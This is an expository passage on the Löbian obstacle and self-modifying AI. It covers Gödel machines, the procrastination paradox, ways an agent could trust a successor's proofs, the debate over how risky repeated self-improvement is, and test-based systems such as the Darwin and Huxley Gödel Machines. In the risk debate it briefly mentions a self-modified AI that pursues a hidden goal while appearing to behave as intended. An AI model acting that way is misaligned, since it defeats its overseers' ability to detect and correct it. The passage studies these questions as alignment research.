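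Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes another way to avoid the obstacle. An agent that allows a second agent to act must affirm in advance that every judgement the second agent might make is correct. The first agent can avoid this by using the second only as an assistant that proves theorems, and checking each finished proof itself. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Since checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, the first agent could benefit from an assistant far better at mathematics than itself. However, a Gödel machine would still have to prove that running the assistant was worth the computing time.

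### Whether comparing whole futures avoids the obstacle

Schmidhuber's target theorem compares the future after a rewrite with the future without it, and does not include the statement that the successor's proofs are true. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contrasts this with the agents that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied. Each of their agents has to prove that creating its successor will achieve a fixed goal, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove only that one course of action has a higher expected utility than another. In the 2011 forum discussion, one participant asked why consistency should be a separate requirement. If an inconsistent successor is likely to do badly, its expected utility will already be lower.

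The example with V on both sides supports this view. When the machine compares two futures, a possible flaw in its logic can cancel out, which cannot happen if it has to prove that its goal will be achieved. But to work out a successor's expected utility, the machine has to establish what the successor will do. If the successor acts on proofs that the old machine would never have found, the other future contains nothing to cancel them.

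Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle does apply to Gödel machines. In their terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain a suggester-verifier agent. If a rewrite would install another Gödel machine with the same formal system, the current machine cannot prove that the new one is consistent.

Fallenstein and Soares also argue that the machine cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than waiting, as the target theorem requires. The machine cannot prove that it is consistent, so it cannot rule out reaching a contradiction if it carries on unchanged. From a contradiction it could prove anything, including a target theorem for a program that happens to be the best one possible. The machine therefore cannot rule out that waiting would turn out extremely well by accident.

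That goes too far, because in some cases even the luckiest accident would come too late. Suppose again that nothing earns more than pressing a lever, and that the searcher needs at least 1,000 steps to produce another target theorem. Even if a contradiction led the searcher to the best possible program, the robot would have lost 1,000 steps of pressing. The machine can therefore prove that it should start pressing now without proving anything about its own consistency. It can also justify switching to the more efficient driving program this way, as long as the searcher behaves the same whether or not the machine switches, because any lucky accident would then happen in both cases.

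The argument by Fallenstein and Soares is much stronger when a rewrite removes or changes the searcher while a better rewrite is still possible. Suppose a candidate would install a route that earns 2 per hour and delete the searcher, while some unknown route earns 5. To prove the candidate is better than waiting, the machine has to show that its searcher will not find the better route early enough. It cannot do this by arguing that no valid proof leads to that route, because that argument assumes its formal system is consistent. It would have to trace what the searcher will do, which may take as long as running it.

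The whole-future comparison thus allows some improvements to the problem solver and some uses of a faster searcher, but it does not supply the general reason for wanting a better searcher, which is that the additional rewrites it finds will be good ones. In the example of the twice-as-fast searcher, the machine has to prove that v is greater than 1. It could do so by proving that the next rewrite will install a particular route that earns 3 per hour. But if it can prove that, it can usually install the route at once, without the faster searcher.

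## Ways for an agent to trust a successor's proofs

An agent cannot avoid the Löbian obstacle by taking as an axiom that everything its successor proves in the same formal system is true, because that would make the system inconsistent. Too much trust also does harm in a way that has little to do with the details of logic. An agent that relies on its successor to do a job may leave the job to it, and if every successor does the same, the job never gets done.

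### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. Fallenstein and Soares imagine it reasoning that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that waiting again still leads to a press. Since a press will come in either case, the agent concludes that it can safely wait, and it does. Every later step is exactly like this one, so it never presses the button.

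The paradox is easy to reproduce in their suggester-verifier model, where an agent departs from its default action only if it has a proof that another action is at least as good. The default here is to press. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step is worth:

EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(next choice)

The agent can then reason:

1. By its own code, its next choice will be either to press or to take an action with a proof that it is at least as good as pressing.
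2. Whatever has a proof is true, so EU(next choice) ≥ 1.
3. Therefore EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), and waiting is acceptable.

If the next choice is also to wait, the second equation becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which any number satisfies. The agent has proved that waiting is worth at least 1, but if it waits forever it achieves nothing.

Step 2 needs the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Without that trust the proof fails, so the agent takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, solves the procrastination paradox. Any remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

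Requiring a strict improvement, as Schmidhuber's original target theorem does, would not stop the agent from putting off the press forever. Suppose that pressing at step n is worth 1 − 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Waiting one more step is then always strictly better. A deadline helps, because the agent can put off the press only until the last step. A penalty for delay also helps. If pressing at step n is worth 0.9ⁿ, waiting loses at least a tenth of the value. The paradox depends on a utility function with a jump, in which any finite delay loses nothing but never pressing loses everything.

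### A tower of systems that counts down

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms saying that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor's theorems in T₆ are true. It can therefore approve the successor by the general argument that fails when both use the same system. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and cannot repeat the argument. All these systems are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the assumption, common among set theorists, that a certain very large infinite set exists.

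Starting higher up takes little space, because the number one million can be written in 20 bits. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein, Soares and Yudkowsky worked. One reviewer suggested using such a tower to any finite depth. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that finite approaches help in a sense but miss the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when applied to themselves, and had no agent that needed a large amount of self-trust. This explains the research programme but isn't an objection to the tower as an engineering solution.

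Each rewrite gives up some theorems. For example, T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ cannot. The number of rewrites also remains finite if a level is added above all the finite ones. An agent on that level can choose a successor on any finite level, such as the trillionth, but each later successor must be on a lower level than the one before.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes keeping the trust outside the logic. The agent reasons in a logic L and separately believes that L's theorems are true of the world. It gives up or adjusts this belief if experience contradicts it, as when a chess program that lacks the castling rule draws a false conclusion about a game. The agent can then accept proofs in L from anyone. A commenter objected that L together with this belief amounts to a stronger system, so the agent can trust agents that use only L but not agents that also hold the belief,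 including itself. The essay's defence was that a successor needs only L to produce its proofs. That is enough for an assistant that proves theorems, but a successor that has to approve its own successors needs the belief too, so the proposal gains only one level of the tower.

### Sequences that never run out

Suppose the numbers go up instead of down, so that each system Tₙ has the axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. The supply of systems is then endless, but raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove this. T₀ therefore proves that all its own theorems are theorems of T₁, and hence true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

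In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition to the axiom. The axiom in Tₙ now states that if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. A calculation confirms the condition for any particular n, so an agent can trust Tₙ₊₁'s proofs whenever it needs to. But the systems build on Peano arithmetic, which cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent. An agent can therefore no longer raise all the indices at once, and the systems are consistent.

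The drawback is that T₀ derives that set theory contains a contradiction. It can still prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent for the same reason as before, and it concludes that the condition must fail for some n, which would require such a contradiction. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes the systems as consistent but unsound. An agent with such a belief can wait forever for a reward, as with the million promised for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

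No cleverer condition can avoid this if every system proves that *all* the next system's theorems are true. To see why, suppose agent n uses Tₙ and has unlimited computing power. It leaves the button alone if Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it, and presses the button otherwise.

1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. Since Tₙ also proves that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, it concludes that some agent after n will press the button.
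3. Agent n therefore leaves the button alone.

The same argument applies to every agent, so nobody presses the button and every system in the sequence has proved a false statement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present an idea of Fallenstein's that lets all generations share one system. The system contains a symbol k for some whole number, but no axiom fixes its value. A new axiom states that if k is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about k, the statement is true of k − 1. This axiom is true whatever the value of k. For k = 0 it is trivially true, because it applies only when k is greater than 0. If all the axioms are true for, say, k = 5, then so are all the theorems, which is what the new axiom states for k = 6.

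Suppose an agent must prove that an action leads to no accident in the next k steps, and its successor takes over after one step. The successor will act only on proofs of safety for k steps. The agent can conclude that the successor will be safe for k − 1 steps, and the step before the takeover brings the total to k. Since k could be any number, a designer outside the system can conclude that the agent is safe for as long as it runs. The system also does not procrastinate. If the goal is to press the button within k steps, waiting fails when k is 0, which the agent cannot rule out. But the agent's goal has to refer to a number that stands for nothing in the world, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to care about such a number.

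### Trust in a limited class of statements

Fallenstein and Christiano found an infinite sequence of sound systems by asking for less. Each Tₙ proves that a theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true only if the theorem has the form

for all l: ψ(k, l)

where a computer can decide ψ(k, l) for any given k and l. An example is "for every l, the robot has not driven off the cliff by step l". If such a statement is false, some particular l is a counterexample, and a finite calculation reveals it. A consistent system therefore cannot prove a false statement of this form, so it is enough for each system to prove that the next one is consistent.

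One such sequence makes use of a countdown that never starts. Let U₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Uⱼ₊₁ be Peano arithmetic plus "Uⱼ is consistent". Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with this added axiom: if set theory contains a contradiction, and the first proof of one has code number m, then Uₘ₋ₙ is consistent. (Tₙ can check by calculation that m is greater than n.) Provided that set theory is consistent, the axiom is true, because its condition is never met. Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering both cases:

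- If set theory has no contradiction, Tₙ₊₁ has none either, because set theory proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁.
- If set theory has a contradiction at m, then Uₘ₋ₙ is consistent by the added axiom, and Uₘ₋ₙ proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁.

Each successor still loses a theorem or two, but none ever falls below Peano arithmetic.

Claims about value have the required form if the agent discounts the future. In the version by Fallenstein and Soares, utility at step t counts γₜ times, and the discount factors γₜ have a finite sum. The target theorem compares two infinite sums, one for the proposed action and one for the default. It is equivalent to the statement that for all N and M,

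(utility of the proposed action in the first N steps) + (the most that all later steps could add) ≥ (utility of the default action in the first M steps)

with every utility multiplied by its discount factor. If the utilities, the discount factors and their sum are computable fractions, a computer can check this for any N and M.

Suppose the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utility lies between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose also that the true value of the proposed action is 0.40 and that of the default is 0.45. The first five steps of the proposed action yield at most 0.40, and later steps add at most 1/32, so its value is at most about 0.431. The first seven steps of the default yield at least 0.45 − 1/128, or about 0.442. Calculating these twelve steps is enough to refute the false target theorem, so a consistent successor cannot prove it.

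An agent using this sequence can approve rewrites indefinitely and has no reason to procrastinate, because discounting removes the jump in utility between a long delay and an endless one. But it doesn't trust a successor's proof that something good will happen *eventually*. For some statements, logic sets a firm limit. A system is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a k such that for all l, ψ(k, l)", for example "there is a day after which the robot never runs out of fuel". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from a theorem that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. The claim that misled the agents with the button also has this form, since it is the claim that there is a later agent k such that no l is a proof that k may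 wait.

### Proofs that make themselves true

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two agents can sometimes rely on each other without either proving that the other's logic is sound, but it does not help an agent trust proofs in general.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program cooperates once it finds a short enough proof that the other will. If the statement "both cooperate" has a short enough proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Critch's theorem, this implication is enough for such a proof to exist when the length limit is large.

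According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have now checked this kind of argument by computer. The programs need not be copies of each other, and a program that always defects cannot exploit them. In a rival method that uses no proofs, each program runs the other's code and responds to the result, but with a small probability it acts without running that code, so the nested simulations eventually end. If that probability is 1 percent, the chain is about 100 simulations long on average. *Math for AI safety* reports that supporters consider this method more robust than the Löbian one.

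Neither method helps an agent decide whether a successor will drive well. A proof that players will cooperate can cause them to cooperate, but a robot's proof that a depot is full of fuel does not fill it. The theorem is therefore more useful for getting several agents to coordinate than for showing that a rewrite is safe.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between a and b. The system's information about its own probabilities is always slightly imprecise, which prevents a contradiction.

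Let G be the statement "the system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the system gave G a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this probability lay between 0.3 and 0.45. It would therefore be certain of G, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave G a probability of 0.6, it would be certain that G was false, so the probability would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. The system is then certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits around 0.5, but it is never certain which side of 0.5 the probability is on.

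Demski and colleagues point out that this system is not computationally feasible. Fallenstein and Soares report that it is also subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable, although far too slow for practical use. It treats probabilities as market prices for tickets that pay a dollar if a statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If it kept selling tickets for 60 cents when it expected its own later price to be 80 cents, a trader could profit again and again by buying now and selling later. So in the long run, its current prices must match the later prices it expects. The algorithm also has a form of self-trust. If it assumes that its later self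 will give a statement a probability above 90 percent, its current probability for the statement under that assumption is at least about 90 percent.

This is close to what an agent needs to value its own further thinking, and the algorithm achieves it without proving that its later beliefs will be true. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only later stages of the same algorithm. A rewrite may produce a different program, whose reliability the agent would have to estimate like any other fact about the world. Demski and Martín Soto tried to build a decision rule on top of logical induction, but this did not lead to a theorem about self-modification.

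*Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, defines trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with these properties have no motive to change them. Tiling is easy to prove for an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. As long as rewards depend on the agent's behaviour and not on its code, a policy that includes self-modification is worth as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it. But this does not involve trust, because the agent has already worked out all its future decisions.

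Demski and colleagues' more interesting theorem concerns an agent that makes each decision separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green, so it presses red. If it does this both times, it gets $5 when it could have had $10. Such an agent has good reason to modify itself, so Demski and colleagues assume that these coordination problems do not arise. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one decision and that the agent knows which decision rule it follows. Under these and two further assumptions, the agent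 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The agent has to know how good its best later action will be, though not what it will do. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they regard the requirement as a weakness. Their theorem also gives conditions under which an agent will choose not to modify itself, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to recognise a *better* successor.

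*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about future value. If the agent underestimates the value of its best later action by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. If the agent learns, its average error goes to zero, but a small average doesn't rule out rare disasters. An agent that makes the largest possible error at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million, and no other errors, has an average error of only 0.000007 of that maximum over the million steps, yet any of those seven errors might lead to a self-modification that ruins it.

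*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This avoids the need for a proof of soundness, but leaves open what happens after the period ends.

### Whether the problem matters

The main argument for working on the obstacle is that small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million rewrites is

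1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky prefers proofs to average scores on test problems for rewrites that could cause a catastrophe, because a machine that made one small rewrite every second would reach a million in less than twelve days. He does not expect a real AI to work like the agents in his models, which he compares to an explanation of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such an explanation is far from enough to build a chess computer, but someone who could not give even that would be confused about the game.

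Christiano later disputed the numbers in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He argues that once AI systems do most of the work of designing AI, a few large improvements will make earlier designs obsolete. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, so he suggests thinking of tens of changes, not billions. At a risk of one in a million each, ten changes carry a total risk of 0.001 percent. Waiting until small changes add up to a 30 percent improvement slows progress by less than a quarter.

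Grouping changes does not by itself make them safer. If 100,000 small changes each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fatal flaw, a package of them has a 9.5 percent chance, and ten such packages bring the total back to 63 percent. Christiano's argument therefore also depends on failures of related changes being highly correlated, and on the old version being able to watch the new one and check its results. If a single hidden flaw would make all the changes fail together, a million changes may be hardly riskier than one. The most dangerous mistake would be one that leaves the program behaving almost as intended while it pursues a different goal and hides this. Christiano thinks engineers can avoid this specific kind of error more easily than errors in general. That is a judgement about future AI systems, and neither his essay nor Yudkowsky's post contains data to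 settle it.

Christiano would also leave the problem to AIs. An AI that reasons as well as a person and shares its designers' values could estimate a new design's reliability as well as they can, and would weigh caution against speed as they would. This assumes that the first such AI already has the right values, but work on self-modification has to assume that too.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that engineers already verify complicated programs without running into Löb's theorem. An agent can choose successors that are easy to reason about. It could divide the robot's possible situations into a few groups, such as "plenty of fuel", "low" and "empty", and record every transition between groups that it cannot rule out. If no path leads to "empty", the robot will never run out of fuel, and a finite search can check this. Steinhardt saw little point in building a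 new branch of logic because one naive strategy fails, and asked for concrete examples where the better methods fail too.

Fallenstein replied that these methods work by following what a particular program does. The first AI in a long series cannot do this for the millionth, which a much cleverer predecessor will design on principles the first AI does not understand. It needs a general reason to expect that each AI will reason correctly about the next, and such reasons run into the obstacle. Fallenstein conceded that ordinary human reasoning avoids this obstacle, but doubted that it could give enough confidence for a billion changes. Both arguments seem right for the cases they cover. Steinhardt's method can show that a successor will stay within limits that can be stated beforehand, whatever it thinks, but not that it will judge well where those limits leave it a choice.

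Several of the 2016 reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would reason by proving theorems. One thought the problem would probably not arise for agents that judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence as people do. Soares largely agreed, and noted that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. But he argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that paradoxes of self-reference are not confined to logic. The probabilistic system that never presses its button supports this last point. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

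Christiano proposes instead that an agent treat its own judgements like those of wise colleagues, as strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. If it learns that it gives a statement a probability of 49 percent and that the statement is true, it changes its mind. It would adopt a new pattern of reasoning because the pattern had led to correct predictions, much as people came to accept the rules of arithmetic. A Gödel machine can take a record of correct predictions into account only if its axioms already specify how past success bears on future reward. Otherwise it has to reject the new pattern, however often the pattern has worked.

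## Machines that were built, first with proofs and then with tests

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it was not feasible to implement the Gödel machine until language models could work as capable agents. The systems that were then named after it choose their rewrites by test results instead of proofs. Before these systems appeared, a few researchers had worked on parts of what a proof-based machine would need.

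### A language for programs that inspect themselves

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber made the most direct attempt in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and continued it in 2012. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described the project's progress in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

He had written a system called Sleight. It translates programs from Scheme, a small language in the Lisp family, into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Unlike most virtual machines, which hide their internal state from the programs they run, Sleight's lets a running program read and change all variables and the call stack, the record of which procedures are waiting for others to finish. Because Sleight also keeps all code in variables, a program can rewrite its own source while it runs.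 A program can easily break itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

Steunebrink planned to run a Gödel machine on Sleight, with the problem solver and proof searcher as separate processes and a third process to divide the time between them. The proof searcher could change all three.

To let a machine control when it inspects itself, rather than doing so only at fixed times, Steunebrink divided Sleight's work into tiny blocks and allowed an interruption between any two of them. This gave about 50 million opportunities a second on a desktop computer of the time. Inspection normally pauses the process being inspected. A program can also inspect a process that keeps running, but if it inspects its own call stack this way, each inspection changes the stack.

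In earlier languages of this kind, programs ran on an imagined endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. Steunebrink objected that the rules of such a machine would be circular or have no foundation. Sleight has one interpreter and a stack of saved states that imitates the tower. This should also help with proofs, since a designer can write down complete axioms for one interpreter but not for an endless series of them.

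Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but the part that would decide whether a rewrite was worthwhile was still missing. In 2013 he was encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a program that Sleight itself could run, so that the proof searcher could reason about them. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work for this. They usually assume that what they reason about does not change during the proof search, but here it included the running prover itself, which also had limited time. He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Steunebrink was not too optimistic that anyone could start a Gödel machine and simply wait for it to improve itself, and he was also working on an architecture that people would teach and correct as it grew.

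### Gödel agents

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers leave out the proof searcher and define a good agent by its results. They start with a set of possible agents and a set of possible environments. An agent's loss in an environment is the difference between its score and the best score that any agent in the set achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss across all the environments is as small as possible.

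Suppose there are two environments. Agent A scores 10 in the first and 2 in the second, B scores 3 and 9, and C scores 7 and 7. The best scores are 10 and 9, so A and B each have a largest loss of 7, while C's is 3. C is the Gödel agent because its largest loss is the smallest, although it isn't the best in either environment.

Agents and environments are Moore machines, which have a fixed number of states and read one symbol and output another at every step. The environment keeps running while an agent works out its next move, so a slow agent loses points. In a small simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues generated 500 random environments with five states each and drew 100,000 random agents for every number of states they tried. The largest loss was smaller for agents with more states, but each added state reduced it by less than the one before.

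They call this result preliminary and leave open how Gödel agents relate to Gödel machines. The simulated agents never rewrote themselves. The method finds a good agent by running every candidate in every environment, which takes five billion steps for each agent size and requires environments that can be restarted.

### From "provable" to "true" in a theorem prover

An agent that relies on another program's proofs needs to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, automated this inference in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as the basis of a popular family of such programs.

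Their method uses two copies of the logic. The outer copy is the one in which HOL4 actually proves theorems. The inner copy exists inside it as data. The outer expression "x + 1" denotes a number, while its inner counterpart is a record that the function called "Suc" applies to the variable called "x". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the inner logic has a proof of a statement.
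2. By a soundness theorem from earlier work, the statement is true in every model, meaning every way of interpreting the inner symbols that satisfies the axioms.
3. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as their outer counterparts. Their software produces a proof of this match for each statement.
4. The statement is therefore true outside the model as well.

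Because of Gödel's second theorem, the construction needs an additional assumption, that a certain very large infinite set exists. The outer logic has this assumption and the inner logic does not, so an agent that reasons in the inner logic cannot take the same step again. The working software thus implements the top level in a sequence of ever weaker systems. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar extended the software with a method that assumes an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

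A machine can thus check an agent's reason for trusting a successor's logic. But the software contains no agent and no axioms about a world in which an agent could earn reward.

### What AI theorem provers change

Automated provers have become far stronger since Steunebrink's interview. In 2026 AI systems find long proofs of research-level theorems, such as OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, and they can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. If such a model biased a Gödel machine's proof search, the machine could find useful proof techniques much sooner than if it searched by their length alone.

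Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI discovery has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking is formal and automatic and takes little effort. In these fields, people supply the standard of success from outside. A Gödel machine also needs someone to supply true axioms about its environment, and improving its prover does not provide them.

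Suppose a coding agent could replace its file-search tool with a faster one. An AI prover might well show in Lean that both tools always return the same results, since this is a statement about two programs. It is much harder to prove that the agent will complete more of its users' tasks, because that depends on how the language model behaves when it uses the new tool and on which tasks people will bring. The model's weights are known numbers, so axioms could describe them completely, but the obvious proof would follow the model's calculation step by step and take longer than running it. The tasks people will bring cannot be deduced from any program.

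Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes to an AI system beneficial is impossible in practice. They point out that a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. AI provers have weakened the first claim for changes that only make a component faster, but it still seems right for changes whose benefit depends on how the language model reacts. Better provers also cannot remove the Löbian obstacle, because the required proof does not exist.

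### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. Their machine consists of coding agents, each made of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools and organises its work. Editing a scaffold is a programming task, so a coding agent can edit its own.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round:

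1. The machine picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high test scores and few children have the best chance, but no agent's chance is zero.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for its scaffold.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

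The child does not have to score higher than its parent. A lower score only reduces its chance of having children of its own. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because a mediocre agent may lead to a very good one several generations later. The rule would be too risky for a robot with a single life, but here a bad rewrite only adds a poor agent to the archive, where the better ones remain.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents mainly on SWE-bench, where an agent has to solve problems in existing software projects. They used SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people had removed unsolvable tasks, and tested most agents on only part of it to save money. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents developed, among other things, better editing tools and ways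 of handling long texts.

In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the new versions, so the agent making the changes never improved. In another, the machine kept no archive and always continued from the latest version. Both variants did worse, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed, at least on these tasks.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent good at programming tasks is also good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues found that this is often wrong. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. They named it after the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom they took the idea of a clade.

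An agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the computing budget runs out:

CMP(a) = E[ the highest U(a′) among all a′ in the final clade of a ]

U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know the CMP during the search, so the machine estimates it by dividing the number of tests passed in the clade so far by the number of tests taken.

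Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests, and its two children have passed 8 and 7 of 20. The estimate for A is 27/60, or 45 percent. Agent B has passed 9 of 20, but its children have passed 13 and 14, so its estimate is 36/60, or 60 percent. The machine will usually extend B, although A itself scored higher. It chooses partly at random, and more so when an agent's clade has taken few tests.

The estimate is an average, whereas the CMP depends on the best descendant, so the estimate is too low for a clade with one very good agent and many poor ones. Wang and colleagues reduce this error by testing promising agents more often. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between the estimate and the best score later found among an agent's descendants was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure.

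Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could carry out the decisions of a Gödel machine. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and there is no reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result does not depend on when a test takes place or what happened before it.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
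- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

Under these assumptions, a child is worth accepting if its clade will produce a better final agent than its parent's clade would without it, and the CMP measures this. But the assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. His robot earns reward throughout its life, cannot try again after driving over a cliff, and cannot use the steps it spends on proofs for driving. The theorem also doesn't establish how well the machine performs when the CMP is estimated.

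In the experiments, each method had a limit of 800 task evaluations. On the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the initial agent's score from 40 to 56.7 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent and an earlier system called SICA reached 50 percent. These scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks, so the difference between the first two is too small to mean much. The difference in computing time was clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

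A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested the resulting agent on tasks from a related collection that the search had not used, it solved 40.1 percent of them, compared with 34.8 percent for the initial agent.

### Later results

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and changes how an agent decides what to rewrite. Earlier systems usually showed the agent the record of one failed task. The new machine can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. A weakness that appears in two failures is more likely to lie in the scaffold than in either task. If another agent solved the task, its record shows what the first agent's attempt lacked.

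With the same language model and 200 evaluations each, the Mendel Gödel Machine went from 68.3 to 78.3 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from 68.3 to 73.3. On a Polyglot subset, both started at 50.8 percent, and the Mendel machine reached 93.2 and the Huxley machine 77.9. When Liu and colleagues combined the scaffold developed on Polyglot with a stronger language model, it solved 96.9 percent of all 225 Polyglot tasks. Cost limited them to a few independent runs, so it is uncertain how much the results would vary.

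The starting score of 68.3 percent is higher than the 56.7 percent the Huxley-Gödel Machine ended with on the same 60 tasks a year earlier. Most of that difference presumably comes from a newer language model, which neither machine can rewrite. Higher scores from one paper to the next are therefore a poor measure of how much self-modification achieves.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tested the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents under stricter conditions. The study used one set of tasks to guide the search and another to score the winning agent, and repeated each experiment twelve times. With two language models and two benchmarks, the average gain over the initial scaffold was between 3.7 and 6.6 percentage points. This is much less than the original gain of 16.7 points, which was measured on the same 60 tasks that had guided the search.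 The models and scaffolds also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the original gain was due to reusing tasks.

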